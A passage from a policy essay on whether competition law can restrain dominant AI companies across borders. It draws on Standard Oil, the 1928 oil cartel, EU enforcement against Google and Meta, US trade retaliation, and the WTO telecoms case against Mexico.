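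Some of the companies later merged again, and the two largest became ExxonMobil in 1999. A paper from the Hoover Institution warns against treating the case as an "unmitigated success", because other regulation in the same period reduced competition and favoured established firms. The break-up is also relevant to Mukunda's claim that the valuations of AI companies make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly. Investors valued Standard's successor companies far more highly than they had valued the original company, and a few firms that avoid competing with each other can be worth as much as a single firm.

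### Standard Oil abroad

Standard Oil was at first the only large supplier of kerosene to foreign buyers. In the 1870s and 1880s, more than half of America's oil output went abroad as kerosene, then the main fuel for lamps, and Standard handled about 90% of those exports. Competition came from other oil fields, and no foreign government forced Standard to give up its position. The Nobel brothers and the Rothschild bank developed the Russian fields at Baku, and in 1892 the London merchant Marcus Samuel, who founded Shell, began sending Russian kerosene to Asia by tanker through the Suez Canal. Royal Dutch produced oil in Sumatra. America's share of world kerosene exports fell from 78% in 1888 to 71% in 1891, and around 1900 Russia briefly produced more crude than the United States. Standard cut prices and tried to buy Shell, without success.

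Germany tried to act on its own. Standard's German subsidiary sold roughly three-quarters of the country's lamp oil, and late in 1912 the government introduced a bill in the Reichstag to move the wholesale trade to a state-supervised monopoly. Deutsche Bank, which owned Romanian oil, stood to gain. Critics asked where the oil would come from if Standard refused to sell, since nobody could show that Romania, Austria and Russia together would send enough. Parliament never passed the bill, and the war in 1914 ended the effort. Germany could legally control sales on its territory, but it had no assured replacement for Standard's oil.

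The American break-up of Standard Oil did not solve Germany's problem either, because the court had designed it to enforce American law and protect American consumers. Standard of New Jersey, the largest of the new companies, kept the German subsidiary, so a customer in Hamburg in 1912 still bought lamp oil from the same firm.

By the 1920s Standard of New Jersey, Royal Dutch Shell and Anglo-Persian, the forerunner of BP, dominated the oil trade outside the United States and the Soviet Union. After a costly price war in India, their heads met in September 1928 at Achnacarry Castle in the Scottish Highlands, officially to shoot grouse. They agreed that each company would keep its existing share of every market, an arrangement they called "As-Is". They would share tankers and storage, and build new plants only as demand grew. They would all charge the price at the American Gulf coast plus freight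 from there, wherever the oil came from. An Indian buyer could therefore pay freight from Texas on oil shipped from nearby Persia.

The agreement left out the American domestic market, where it would have broken antitrust law. American law also helped the companies abroad, because a 1918 Act let exporters combine for foreign trade if they did not harm competition at home. Seventeen American oil companies formed an export association under it, but the association did not last. National antitrust law worked inside the United States, and the companies moved their collusion to markets where nobody enforced such a law. Later doctrines let authorities pursue some foreign cartels that hurt their own consumers, but in 1928 a country harmed this way could do little.

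Several home governments sided with the cartel. The British government had owned a majority of Anglo-Persian since 1914. Two months before Achnacarry, American companies had joined British, Dutch and French ones in the Red Line Agreement, which barred the partners from seeking oil separately across most of the former Ottoman Empire. The State Department had pressed for the American companies to get a share. When the Federal Trade Commission's staff exposed the cartel in 1952, the Justice Department was preparing a criminal case. In January 1953 President Truman had it reduced to a civil case because he needed the same companies to keep oil flowing from the Middle East.

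The cartel was weaker than its terms suggest. Independent American exporters, Romania and the Soviet Union kept selling outside it, which undermined the big companies' collusion and forced them to renegotiate in 1930, 1932 and 1934. The Second World War ended the cartel.

### How well the comparisons fit AI firms

The most obvious difference is that no AI developer has an army, as the Company did. Mukunda suggests that drones may make soldiers less necessary, however, and OpenAI has worked with the defence firm Anduril on countering enemy drones. In June 2025 the US Army made technology executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, which Dalrymple thinks puts them ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts in one way. The opposite reading is at least as plausible, since reserve officers take orders from the army.

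The East India Company's army is also weaker evidence than it seems about whether a firm could escape state control. By Mukunda's count it was twice the size of Britain's own, and its men swore their oath to the Company, yet it never fought the British state. When the Crown took it over, about 10,000 European soldiers objected to being transferred without their consent, and most took their discharge and went home. The officers had families, property and loyalties in Britain. AI that reliably obeyed its owner would have no such ties, so an AI company with far less visible force than the East India Company could be harder for its government to take over. Standard Oil, which had no armed force and lost in court, is a better guide to AI firms as they are now.

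A second difference is that an AI company has no charter that expires. Like Standard Oil, it is an ordinary corporation, so a government that wants to limit it has to pass a law, win a case or use an existing power. The US government has many such powers, including export law, procurement and permits for power stations, and the Commerce Department used export law in June. But none of them comes up for renewal on a known date, as a charter does. Stanger proposes something like a charter for the small community AI systems she would place in public libraries. Each would shut down after a fixed term, three years in her example, unless its local board renewed it. If the largest developers needed a similar expiring licence, they would have to argue for their powers, and the government would not have to prove harm first.

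A renewal date helps only if the legislators who decide on renewal are independent of the company. Dalrymple compares the East India Company's shareholders in Parliament with technology firms' political spending today. According to Mukunda, AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one congressional primary in New York. The result was mixed, because the winner had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, whereas Fox lost his job over his India bill.

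The situation abroad looks more like Standard Oil's than the Company's. Chinese developers give AI customers another source of supply, roughly as Baku did for kerosene buyers, which makes it hard for an American firm to charge whatever it likes. But competing firms can also collude. At Achnacarry, a few oil companies of similar strength, tired of a price war, agreed to divide the world market because that was easier than winning it, and the public did not learn the details for 24 years. Two or three leading AI developers could do the same with prices or with the countries they serve. American and Chinese firms would probably find it harder to collude with each other than with firms at home, since both governments treat AI as a contest. Sellers outside a cartel would therefore limit its power, as the Soviet Union limited the power of the oil companies. A buyer that could not use Chinese models,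 because of security concerns or American pressure, would lose that protection.

The AI case looks worst on speed. Stanger argued in 2025 that technology firms were repeating colonisation at a faster pace, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). Her example of fast entry was DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, but that was a government project, so it shows little about firms overpowering a government. Her general point still holds, because the Standard Oil case took four and a half years from the first filing to the Supreme Court, while Davidson's imagined company has nine months to turn its lead into factories.

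Governments also get information faster now. London learned of the Bengal grant eight months late, while Washington read about Fable's weaknesses within days of its release. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, American developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. But the agencies run the tests in secret and foreign governments see none of the results, so a health ministry in Brazil is not much better informed than Parliament was in 1766.

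Both analogies fail most clearly because a trained model can be copied and run in any number of places at once, whereas two armies cannot both hold Bengal and a barrel of kerosene can be burned only once. Licensing of the kind that spread Burton's process would therefore suit a model better than a break-up. The physical bottleneck is the computing power that models run on, which is much more like oil, and countries would still have to buy it. Germany's 1912 bill could not have created another source of kerosene, but a country with a copy of a frontier model and the chips to run it could keep using the model after the developer cut it off. It would still fall behind when the next model came out.

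## How far does national competition law reach across borders?

When the oil companies divided up the world market at Achnacarry in 1928, a state's antitrust law mostly stopped at its border. The US Supreme Court had taken that view in 1909, when a banana company complained that its American rival, United Fruit, had got Costa Rican soldiers to seize its plantation. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law of the place where someone acts decides whether the act is legal. Courts have since moved far from that position, and competition authorities now regularly give orders to companies based on other continents. Several recent orders concern AI.

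### How a law reaches a foreign company

The Alcoa case of 1945 extended American competition law to agreements made abroad by foreign companies. French, German, Swiss and British aluminium producers, along with a Canadian company, had set up a joint company in Switzerland to limit output. From 1936 members had to pay for any output above their quotas, and sales to the United States counted towards the quotas. Judge Learned Hand ruled that the agreement broke American law because the members meant to restrict imports into the United States and could not show that the agreement had no effect on those imports. Under this rule, known as the effects doctrine, a state may apply its law to conduct abroad that has consequences at home.

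EU competition law also came to cover conduct abroad, through separate court rulings. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, let the European Commission pursue Finnish, Canadian and American producers over prices they had allegedly fixed outside Europe, because they had carried out the agreement by selling to European customers. Some of the Americans belonged to an export association that was exempt from antitrust law at home. The court rejected this defence because American law allowed such associations but did not require anyone to join one. It later threw out most of the Commission's case for lack of proof, but its ruling on jurisdiction stood. In 2017, in a case about the chip maker Intel, it confirmed that EU law also covers conduct abroad whose effects in the EU are foreseeable, immediate and substantial.

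EU merger control applies to companies wherever they are based. They generally have to notify the European Commission if together they sell more than €5 billion a year worldwide and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million a year in the EU. In 2001 the Commission prohibited General Electric from buying Honeywell for about $42 billion, although both companies were American and the US Justice Department had agreed to the deal with conditions. The companies gave up the deal because they needed to keep selling aircraft parts in Europe.

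The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), adopted in 2022, goes further because the Commission does not have to prove dominance or abuse. The Act covers a list of services, including search engines, app stores and cloud computing. A company is normally a "gatekeeper" if it runs a listed service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and either is worth at least €75 billion or has annual EU sales of at least €7.5 billion. Gatekeepers must follow set rules from the start, including not favouring their own products in search results. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. It has designated mostly American companies, which is a large part of why the US government objects to the Act.

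### How the EU changed Android

The clearest example of a foreign company obeying such an order is Google's changes to Android, the operating system on most of the world's phones. In 2018 the Commission found that Google had used Android to protect its search engine. Phone makers that wanted Google's app store also had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser, and could not sell phones running altered versions of Android. Google had to stop within 90 days, even while it appealed. That October it began licensing the app store separately in Europe, for a fee, and let phone makers sell altered versions there. It later added a screen where Europeans choose a search engine when they set up a new phone.

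The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion against Google, according to its press release on the final judgment, *Google Android* (2026). The Commission opened its investigation in April 2015, according to PPC Land's *Google loses 4.1 billion Android fine as EU court dismisses appeal*, so the case lasted more than 11 years. Google changed its contracts long before the case ended, but it still handles about nine in ten European searches. An authority can therefore change a foreign firm's behavior fairly quickly without much affecting its market position.

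### What authorities have done about AI firms

In July 2024 the Commission, the FTC, the US Justice Department and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They warned that a few companies might control the chips, data and expertise that others need, that firms powerful in older digital markets might extend their power to AI, and that partnerships with AI developers might let large companies steer the market. They did not set up joint enforcement and stressed that their decisions would "always remain sovereign and independent".

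Merger law fit the partnerships badly. In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The Commission had already dropped its interest in Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff. The deal fell below the EU's thresholds, and the Court of Justice had just ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Germany's authority thought the Inflection deal was a merger, but it could not act because Inflection did hardly any business in Germany. Rules based on local sales can miss an AI developer whose researchers and models matter long before it has many customers.

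The FTC studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with their cloud suppliers and warned in January 2025 that these deals could tie developers to one supplier, but it accused nobody of breaking the law. The main American order that affects AI came from a case about search. A federal judge had found that Google kept its search monopoly illegally, and in September 2025 he barred it from making exclusive contracts for Search or its Gemini assistant and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

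European authorities have been more active since then. The table draws on two law firm briefings from November 2026, Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* and Mayer Brown's *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?*.

| Authority | Company | Action | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian competition authority | Meta | Interim measures over rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, December 2025 | Commission has taken up the same conduct |
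| European Commission | Meta | Order to restore rivals' free access to WhatsApp, June 2026 | Main investigation continues |
| European Commission | Google | DMA orders to open Android to rival assistants and share search data, July 2026 | Google has appealed |
| European Commission | Google | Investigation of its use of YouTube data to train AI while barring rivals from doing so | Open |
| European Commission | Amazon, Microsoft | Preliminary finding that their cloud services belong under the DMA, June 2026 | Final decision pending |
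| CMA | Google | Draft rule adding AI assistants to the screens where users choose a search engine | Under consultation |

Meta's ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp took effect in January 2026. Until then, people could use WhatsApp to reach ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that the extra traffic strained its systems, and that its new fee had restored access anyway. The Commission rejected all three arguments and ordered Meta to give rivals free access for up to three years while it investigates (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). It was only the second such order under the EU's current enforcement rules. Meta said that it would appeal (Agence Europe, *Meta has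 five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*).

The Android orders are more intrusive. They would let rival assistants wake up when a user speaks to a phone and carry out tasks in other apps, as Google's Gemini can. Google must also give competitors anonymised records of what people search for, which results they see and which they click on. The Commission included AI services that search the web among these competitors, so OpenAI could in principle learn from Google's users. Macfarlanes expects Google to argue that the orders endanger privacy and security. Google has also reportedly asked the EU's General Court to suspend the data-sharing duty until it rules. Google has a serious point, because it cannot get the data back if it later wins. But the court has ruled on only one earlier request to suspend a DMA requirement, and it refused that request.

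The cloud decision would affect AI developers as well as the cloud companies, since most developers rent their computers. Amazon has about 30% of the European market and Microsoft 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Once designated, the two companies would have six months to make their services work with rivals' and make it easier for customers to leave. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* said the decision was expected in November but could slip, and TechRadar's sources still put it a few weeks away.

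All the European cases in the table start from a company's power in an older market, such as messaging, search or cloud computing. None alleges dominance of AI itself, which is reasonable while several developers are nearly level, so nobody has yet tested the law on a dominant AI developer. The Commission's new guidelines on abuse of dominance suggest how it might treat one. Mayer Brown points out that a dominant firm that offers an input for others to build on, such as a connection to its model, may break the law by restricting access, even if rivals could manage without that input. Under that rule, OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor could have raised a competition problem in Europe if OpenAI had been dominant.

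### Harm that home law ignores

US antitrust law allows a company to dominate frontier AI by building better models. Hand defended that rule in Alcoa, writing that a successful competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins". In 2004 the Supreme Court called charging monopoly prices "an important element of the free-market system", because the hope of earning them encourages firms to take risks. That is a fair argument for letting AI developers profit from models that cost billions to train, but it does little to address a foreign government's worry about a permanent monopoly.

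A company that broke American antitrust law would face less legal risk from its foreign customers than from its American ones. Congress has treated exports leniently since the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which oil companies used. That Act covers only goods, so it would not protect companies that sell access to AI models over the internet. But a 1982 law lets exporters of services, including data services, apply to the Commerce Department for a certificate. The certificate shields them from most antitrust liability if their plans do not harm competition in the United States. Two American AI developers could in principle apply for one to set prices jointly abroad.

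The Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982 puts conduct in foreign markets outside the main American antitrust law unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable" effect on American trade and the claim arises from that effect. The Supreme Court applied the Act to a worldwide vitamin cartel in *F. Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004). Distributors in Ukraine, Australia, Ecuador and Panama had bought vitamins outside the United States at inflated prices and sued in an American court. The cartel had also harmed American buyers, but the Court held that the foreign buyers could not sue if their own losses were independent of that harm.

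The distributors then argued that the two harms were connected, because the cartel had to keep American prices high to stop traders from buying cheap vitamins there and shipping them abroad. In 2005 the appeals court found this link too indirect. An AI monopolist might similarly need high prices in every country to stop resellers from offering cheap access across borders, but after *Empagran* a hospital in Brazil probably could not use that fact to sue in California.

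Foreign governments, including those of Germany, Canada and Japan, had also asked the Court to keep such claims out. They offered amnesty to cartel members that confessed, and they feared that none would confess if doing so invited American lawsuits for triple damages from buyers all over the world. They preferred to protect their own customers under their own laws. Most countries' competition laws, and the EU's, likewise cover harm in the home market and leave purely foreign harm to other governments. This arrangement works if each buyer's own government can act effectively against the seller.

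### Markets a company can leave

Many governments can't enforce their competition law against a foreign AI company. American courts generally refuse to collect another government's fines, so a fine on an American company works only if the company has money or property in the country that imposed it, or wants to keep selling there. An AI company can serve a small country from computers abroad without having an office there.

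Suppose a developer makes a profit of $30 million a year in a small country, and the country orders it to give local rivals cheap access to its model. If obeying would cost the developer $50 million a year, it would do better to leave. The same order would be worth obeying in a market where the developer earns $3 billion. The developer may also reject an order that it could easily afford if it expects other countries to issue similar ones.

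In 2023 Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada rather than pay publishers under a new law. Even the EU is somewhat exposed to such tactics. In 2024 Apple delayed some of its AI features there and blamed the Digital Markets Act, although it still sold its phones in every member state.

A country that loses one AI supplier can turn to another if good ones remain. If only one supplier is left, its threat to withdraw is very strong, so a small country's competition authority has the least power when it needs it most. Open-weight models would reduce the harm from a withdrawal.

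### When the home government hits back

Governments have long resented foreign antitrust orders. In the 1970s, most of the complaints came from Europe and were about American orders. In 1980, Britain passed a law that let ministers forbid British companies to comply with such foreign orders and let the companies recover part of the triple damages they had paid in American courts. Today the US government complains about EU orders, and it has more leverage than Britain had.

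On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search and for restricting what app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its app store. The US Trade Representative complained of "massive uncertainty" for American exporters (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day President Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices are unreasonable or discriminatory. He predicted that the EU's penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The fine was about a quarter of one per cent of Alphabet's $403 billion revenue in the previous year, and a broad American tariff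 could cost European exporters far more than the fine cost Google.

The pressure continued in October, when the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, told the Financial Times that European companies could face "devastating" retaliation if Brussels restricted American technology firms, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare (*Ambasadorul SUA avertizează UE cu privire la ”represalii devastatoare*). That month POLITICO reported, in a passage that the campaigner Penfrat (2026) posted, that Washington had again refused to lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. Linking the two gives steelmakers a reason to lobby against rules that protect users of phones and search engines.

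In September the US Justice Department also asked the EU's General Court to let it support Elon Musk's social network X, which is challenging a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. X had already taken steps to comply. Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* quotes an American official who accused the Commission of targeting companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The objection is weak in X's case because X serves European users and has its EU headquarters in Ireland. It is also hard to reconcile with the Alcoa ruling, which America used for decades against companies with weaker ties to its territory.

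American critics have some grounds for suspicion. France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, described €4.6 billion from a Google fine as new revenue that should reduce what member states pay into the EU budget. Puzder asked whether the DMA was meant to manage competition or to take money from American companies. The Commission replies that it applies the same rules to everyone, and it has designated TikTok's Chinese owner as a gatekeeper. The size of a fine also matters less to rivals than the change in conduct that comes with it.

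By late November the United States had mostly not carried out its threat over digital rules. National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* reports that it proposed tariffs of up to 15% on European goods on 25 November, but based them on a finding of industrial overcapacity. Three days later an opinion article, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), urged the president to open the July investigation formally, which suggests that he had not yet done so. TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reported that the State Department had meanwhile objected to a separate proposal for an EU-wide tax on large digital companies.

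The Commission has not visibly backed down. It issued its orders on Android and search data in the same month as Trump's threat, and a spokesperson, quoted in Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, said the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. But outsiders can see only the cases the Commission brings, not any it delays to avoid a quarrel. A country with a smaller market than the EU's would have even more reason to delay such cases.

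### Are many authorities enough?

A defender of the present system can point out that an authority can act without other countries' agreement. The EU did not have to ask Washington before it made Google change Android, whereas the United States could refuse to sign a treaty or weaken it during the negotiations. Authorities can also make up for each other's delays or inaction. Italy acted against Meta six months before the Commission did. When Nvidia tried to buy Arm, the British company whose chip designs are in nearly every phone, the FTC sued, while the Commission and the CMA opened in-depth reviews. Nvidia gave up the $40 billion deal in February 2022, and any one of the three might have been able to stop it. If one authority is timid or under political pressure, a company still has to satisfy the others, whereas a mistake by a single world authority could apply everywhere.

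This argument is strong for mergers, since a company can't easily complete a purchase in some countries and not in others. It is weaker for conduct. Companies sometimes apply the strictest country's rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than several, which the law professor Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. But online services are easy to vary by country. Google changed its Android contracts in Europe only, and the Commission's WhatsApp order covers the EU and its close neighbours in the European Economic Area. A startup in Nairobi that wants to offer Kenyans an AI assistant on WhatsApp gains nothing from that order unless Meta extends the terms to Kenya or Kenya's own authority wins the same ones.

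Overlap between authorities also helps less when they share the same weakness. A second or third authority may catch a violation that the first missed, but it can't help if no violation exists, as with a monopoly won by better research. Jurisdictions that trade heavily with the United States are exposed to the same tariffs, so one US threat can discourage many authorities at once. Slowness is another shared weakness. The Commission acted against Meta about five months after the ban took effect, which is fast for competition law, but a market where one company is pulling ahead could tip in that time.

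No competition authority could have helped the foreign customers who lost access to Fable in June 2026, because Anthropic was obeying its own government. Nvidia has likewise been caught between two governments. In 2020 China's market regulator approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers with its AI chips on fair terms. From 2022 American export controls barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and Nvidia complied. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law and the 2020 conditions, without explaining how. Two months later, according to the White House, China agreed to end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce, which made Nvidia's promise of fair supply a matter for negotiation between the two governments.

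## What have states agreed before about dominant firms and shared access?

Governments have tried three times since the 1940s to write global competition rules, but none of the attempts produced a binding obligation. Agreements covering one region or one industry have done better, and one of them made Mexico dismantle a telephone cartel in 2004.

### Three attempts at world competition rules

During the Second World War, American investigators uncovered deals in which American, British and German companies had divided up world markets. In one, Standard Oil of New Jersey had agreed to stay out of most of the chemical business, and Germany's IG Farben had agreed to stay out of oil. The United States therefore wanted an antitrust chapter in the charter of a planned International Trade Organization (ITO), and 53 countries signed that charter in Havana in March 1948.

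Chapter V of the Havana Charter obliged members to prevent business practices that limited access to markets or fostered monopolistic control, if these harmed trade. It covered single firms as well as cartels, provided they had effective control of trade in a product among several countries. A government could complain to the International Trade Organization (ITO), which would gather evidence, hear both sides and decide whether the practice was harmful. If it was, the ITO could ask the governments concerned to stop it and recommend ways to do so. The ITO had no power over the companies, and a government that did nothing only had to explain why.

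Even this mild chapter never took effect. When President Truman sent the charter to Congress, protectionists thought it opened the American market too far, while many business groups disliked its many exceptions for other governments' trade barriers. Truman gave up on it in December 1950. Most other countries had been waiting for the United States to join, since a trade organisation without the largest trading nation was of little use to them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, intended as a stopgap, survived without an antitrust chapter. A UN committee drafted a similar antitrust agreement in 1953, but the Eisenhower administration rejected it, partly because few other countries had the laws to carry it out.

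In the 1970s developing countries pushed for international rules on multinational companies. Nearly all of these companies were based in rich countries, whose governments would accept only a voluntary text. In December 1980 the UN General Assembly adopted principles and rules on restrictive business practices, usually called the Set. Under the Set, firms should not abuse a dominant position, for example by selling below cost to eliminate competitors. A group of government experts discusses the Set every year, but its rules bar the group from acting as a tribunal or judging any company.

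The Set may still have had some influence. UNCTAD's *Report on the implementation of the Set of Multilaterally Agreed Equitable Principles* (2025) calls it the only internationally agreed instrument on competition. Only 24 countries had competition laws when the General Assembly adopted the Set, and about 140 have them now. But UNCTAD runs the Set, so it has an interest in crediting it, and many countries passed such laws because they wanted to join the EU, satisfy lenders or move away from central planning.

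Governments reviewed the Set, the UN's agreed principles on competition, in Geneva in July 2025. Their resolution, published in UNCTAD's *Report of the Ninth United Nations Conference* (2025), "encourages" states to apply the Set and "requests" them to help their competition authorities cooperate. It also recommends another conference in 2030. UNCTAD's staff proposed suspending the informal working groups until more resources were available, but the group on cross-border cartels was still comparing cases a year later.

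CUTS (2026), a consumer policy organisation, reported that when the experts met again in July 2026, participants worried that a few large technology firms held the data, AI capabilities and digital infrastructure that others need. Participants recommended more information sharing and closer coordination. In the opening speech, published as UNCTAD's *23rd Session of the Intergovernmental Group of Experts on Competition Law*, the speaker said that competition actions in digital markets had risen from 14 in 2020 to 153 in 2024. UNCTAD lacks the power to oversee a global platform, and the speaker acknowledged that no single authority can do so alone.

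The third attempt took place in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which, unlike the UN, has a system for ruling on disputes. At the EU's urging, trade ministers set up a working group on competition in Singapore in 1996. By 2003 the EU was proposing a modest agreement under which members would ban the worst cartels, apply their competition laws without discriminating against foreigners, and follow fair procedures. WTO panels could have reviewed whether a country's written laws met these standards, but not its decisions in particular cases.

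Many developing countries saw little benefit in the proposal. They feared that the rule against discrimination would stop them from favouring local firms, and many had no competition law. They most wanted protection from export cartels and dominant multinationals, which the proposal mostly left out. American antitrust officials also had doubts, because they did not want trade negotiators to bargain over antitrust or trade panels to second-guess prosecutors. The ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed in September 2003, partly over competition and the other Singapore issues, and WTO members dropped competition from the negotiations in August 2004.

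### Europe's supranational regime

European states agreed on common competition rules, something WTO members failed to do. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries gave a shared authority power over cartels and mergers in coal and steel, largely because France feared that the big German steel groups would re-form. The Treaty of Rome extended competition rules to most of the economy in 1957, and from 1962 the Commission could investigate companies and fine them.

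These rules bind companies directly, so enforcing them doesn't depend on a government that would rather protect its own firm. In February 2019 the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which the German and French governments had openly supported. Both governments, among the most powerful in the EU, complained and called for different merger rules, but they accepted the decision. A rule on a dominant AI firm would require the United States or China to accept similar decisions against their own leading companies.

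Member states accepted this power because it came with access to each other's customers. Abolishing tariffs would have achieved little if cartels had then divided up the market along the old borders. A state can leave the regime only by leaving the EU, as Britain did. Unlike any worldwide body, the EU also has a court whose rulings national judges follow, and a budget and parliament that make it easier for members to accept losing a case.

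Other regions have copied parts of the model. UNCTAD's 2025 report lists a competition protocol that African states adopted in 2023 for their continental free trade area, and competition provisions in a trade pact among 15 Asian and Pacific economies. The trade pact's dispute system doesn't cover those provisions, so a member that ignores them risks little.

### Rules for "major suppliers" of telephone service

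In the 1990s most countries still had one telephone company that owned the lines into people's homes. Many WTO members were ready to let foreign competitors in, but that promise meant little if the old monopoly could refuse to connect a newcomer's calls or charge a ruinous price to connect them. When 69 governments concluded a telecoms agreement in 1997, most of them also adopted a short text called the Reference Paper, which set out what they had to require of their dominant telephone companies. Each government could adopt all of it, part of it or none. *Mexico*, a study by the economist Neven and the trade lawyer Mavroidis, counts 69 WTO members that adopted at least part.

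The Reference Paper applies to a "major supplier". This is a company that can "materially affect the terms of participation", in price and supply, in the market for basic telephone services, either because it controls essential facilities, such as the local lines, or because of its position in the market. The main duties apply without proof of abuse.

A government that adopts the text in full has to prevent its major suppliers, acting alone or together, from anti-competitive practices such as using information from competitors against them or withholding technical details that competitors need. The government also has to ensure that other companies can connect to a major supplier's network at any technically feasible point. The supplier has to offer them terms as good as those it gives its own services, at "cost-oriented" rates.

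The government owes these duties, not the telephone company. If the company breaks the rules and the government does nothing, another WTO member can bring a case against the government. A complainant that wins can eventually raise tariffs on the loser's exports, including products unrelated to telephones.

### The case against Mexico

Mexico privatized its state telephone monopoly, Telmex, in 1990 and later opened long-distance service to competition. By the time of the dispute, 27 carriers offered long-distance service. Foreigners could own at most 49% of a carrier, and none of the American companies could deliver its own calls inside Mexico. To connect a call from Chicago to Guadalajara, AT&T had to pay a Mexican carrier to complete it.

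Under Mexican rules, all carriers had to charge the same price for connecting calls from abroad. The carrier with the most outgoing calls, which was Telmex by a wide margin, negotiated that price for everyone. The rules then divided incoming calls among the carriers according to their shares of outgoing calls. A small carrier that handled 5% of outgoing calls, for example, was entitled to 5% of incoming calls. If AT&T sent 20% of its calls to Mexico through that carrier, the carrier had to pass three-quarters of them on to its competitors, along with most of the payment, so it would have gained nothing by secretly offering AT&T a discount. Mexican law had in effect created a cartel run by its largest member, and Neven and Mavroidis conclude that the system led Telmex to set roughly the price a monopolist would have chosen.

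The United States complained in August 2000. *Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*, the US Trade Representative's summary of the case, shows how slowly it moved. The United States asked for a panel in November 2000, but WTO members put off the decision, and it did not make a new request until February 2002. The panel started work that August and twice postponed its report, partly because translating documents between Spanish and English took time. It published the report in April 2004.

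Mexico argued that its carriers were only obeying the law, so their conduct could not count as anti-competitive. The panel rejected this, because the point of the commitment was to limit what a government may allow or require. It found that Mexico had broken its obligations in three ways:

- It had not ensured that Telmex connected American carriers' calls at cost-oriented rates.
- It had not prevented a major supplier's anti-competitive practices, and had instead required price-fixing and market-sharing.
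- It had not ensured reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its telecoms networks.

Mexico won on one point because it had made no commitments on calls that American companies supplied into Mexico without using their own lines.

The panel had to decide what "anti-competitive practices" meant, because the Reference Paper gives examples but no definition. It cited the Havana Charter, which never took force, and the UN Set, which contains only recommendations, to show that the term included price-fixing and market-sharing. Both texts thus helped to decide a binding case.

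Mexico did not appeal, and on 1 June 2004 WTO members adopted the report. The same day the two governments agreed how to carry it out, according to ITU's *World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement Body Adopts Panel Report on Mexican Measures*. Mexico would abolish the single price, the division of incoming calls and Telmex's role as negotiator within two months, and let companies buy and resell international calls within 13 months. In return, the United States accepted that Mexico would keep banning a cheaper method of routing calls that bypassed the carriers' usual payments. Mexico published the resale rules on 12 August 2005, about six weeks late and almost five years after the complaint, and the United States declared itself satisfied.

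The Mexico telecoms case shows that a WTO panel can rule on market power and that its ruling can have an effect. CUTS's *The Mexico Telecoms Case* (2023) notes that this was the first WTO dispute solely about services, so the panel had no earlier rulings to follow. No later panel seems to have tested the Reference Paper, which could mean that governments mostly obey it or that they rarely find such a case worth bringing.

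Neven and Mavroidis think the panel got the law wrong. They argue that the American carriers were buying a service from Telmex, not selling one in Mexico, and that the Reference Paper protects foreign firms that enter a market, not foreign buyers of its exports. They also doubt that a panel of trade experts should have chosen the method for calculating a telephone company's costs, and they do not believe the text covers cartels. The first objection matters for AI because a hospital in Brazil that uses an American model is buying an American export. If Neven and Mavroidis are right, an AI agreement modeled on the Reference Paper would help a Brazilian developer that wanted to sell in the United States but would do little for the hospital.

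Sprint, a smaller American carrier, made a deal with Telmex in the mid-1990s, and AT&T and MCI had to settle for smaller Mexican partners. By the account Neven and Mavroidis cite, AT&T and MCI then asked the US Trade Representative for help. Only governments can bring WTO cases, so a company or customer with a good complaint needs a government willing to pursue it for years.

### Mining technology on the deep seabed

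Governments have also agreed to make leading companies share a technology, most ambitiously in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed, beyond any country's waters, the "common heritage of mankind". The minerals of most interest were in potato-sized lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lying several kilometres down. A few industrial countries and their companies were developing the equipment to collect them, and developing countries feared that these companies would take the best sites before anyone else could start.

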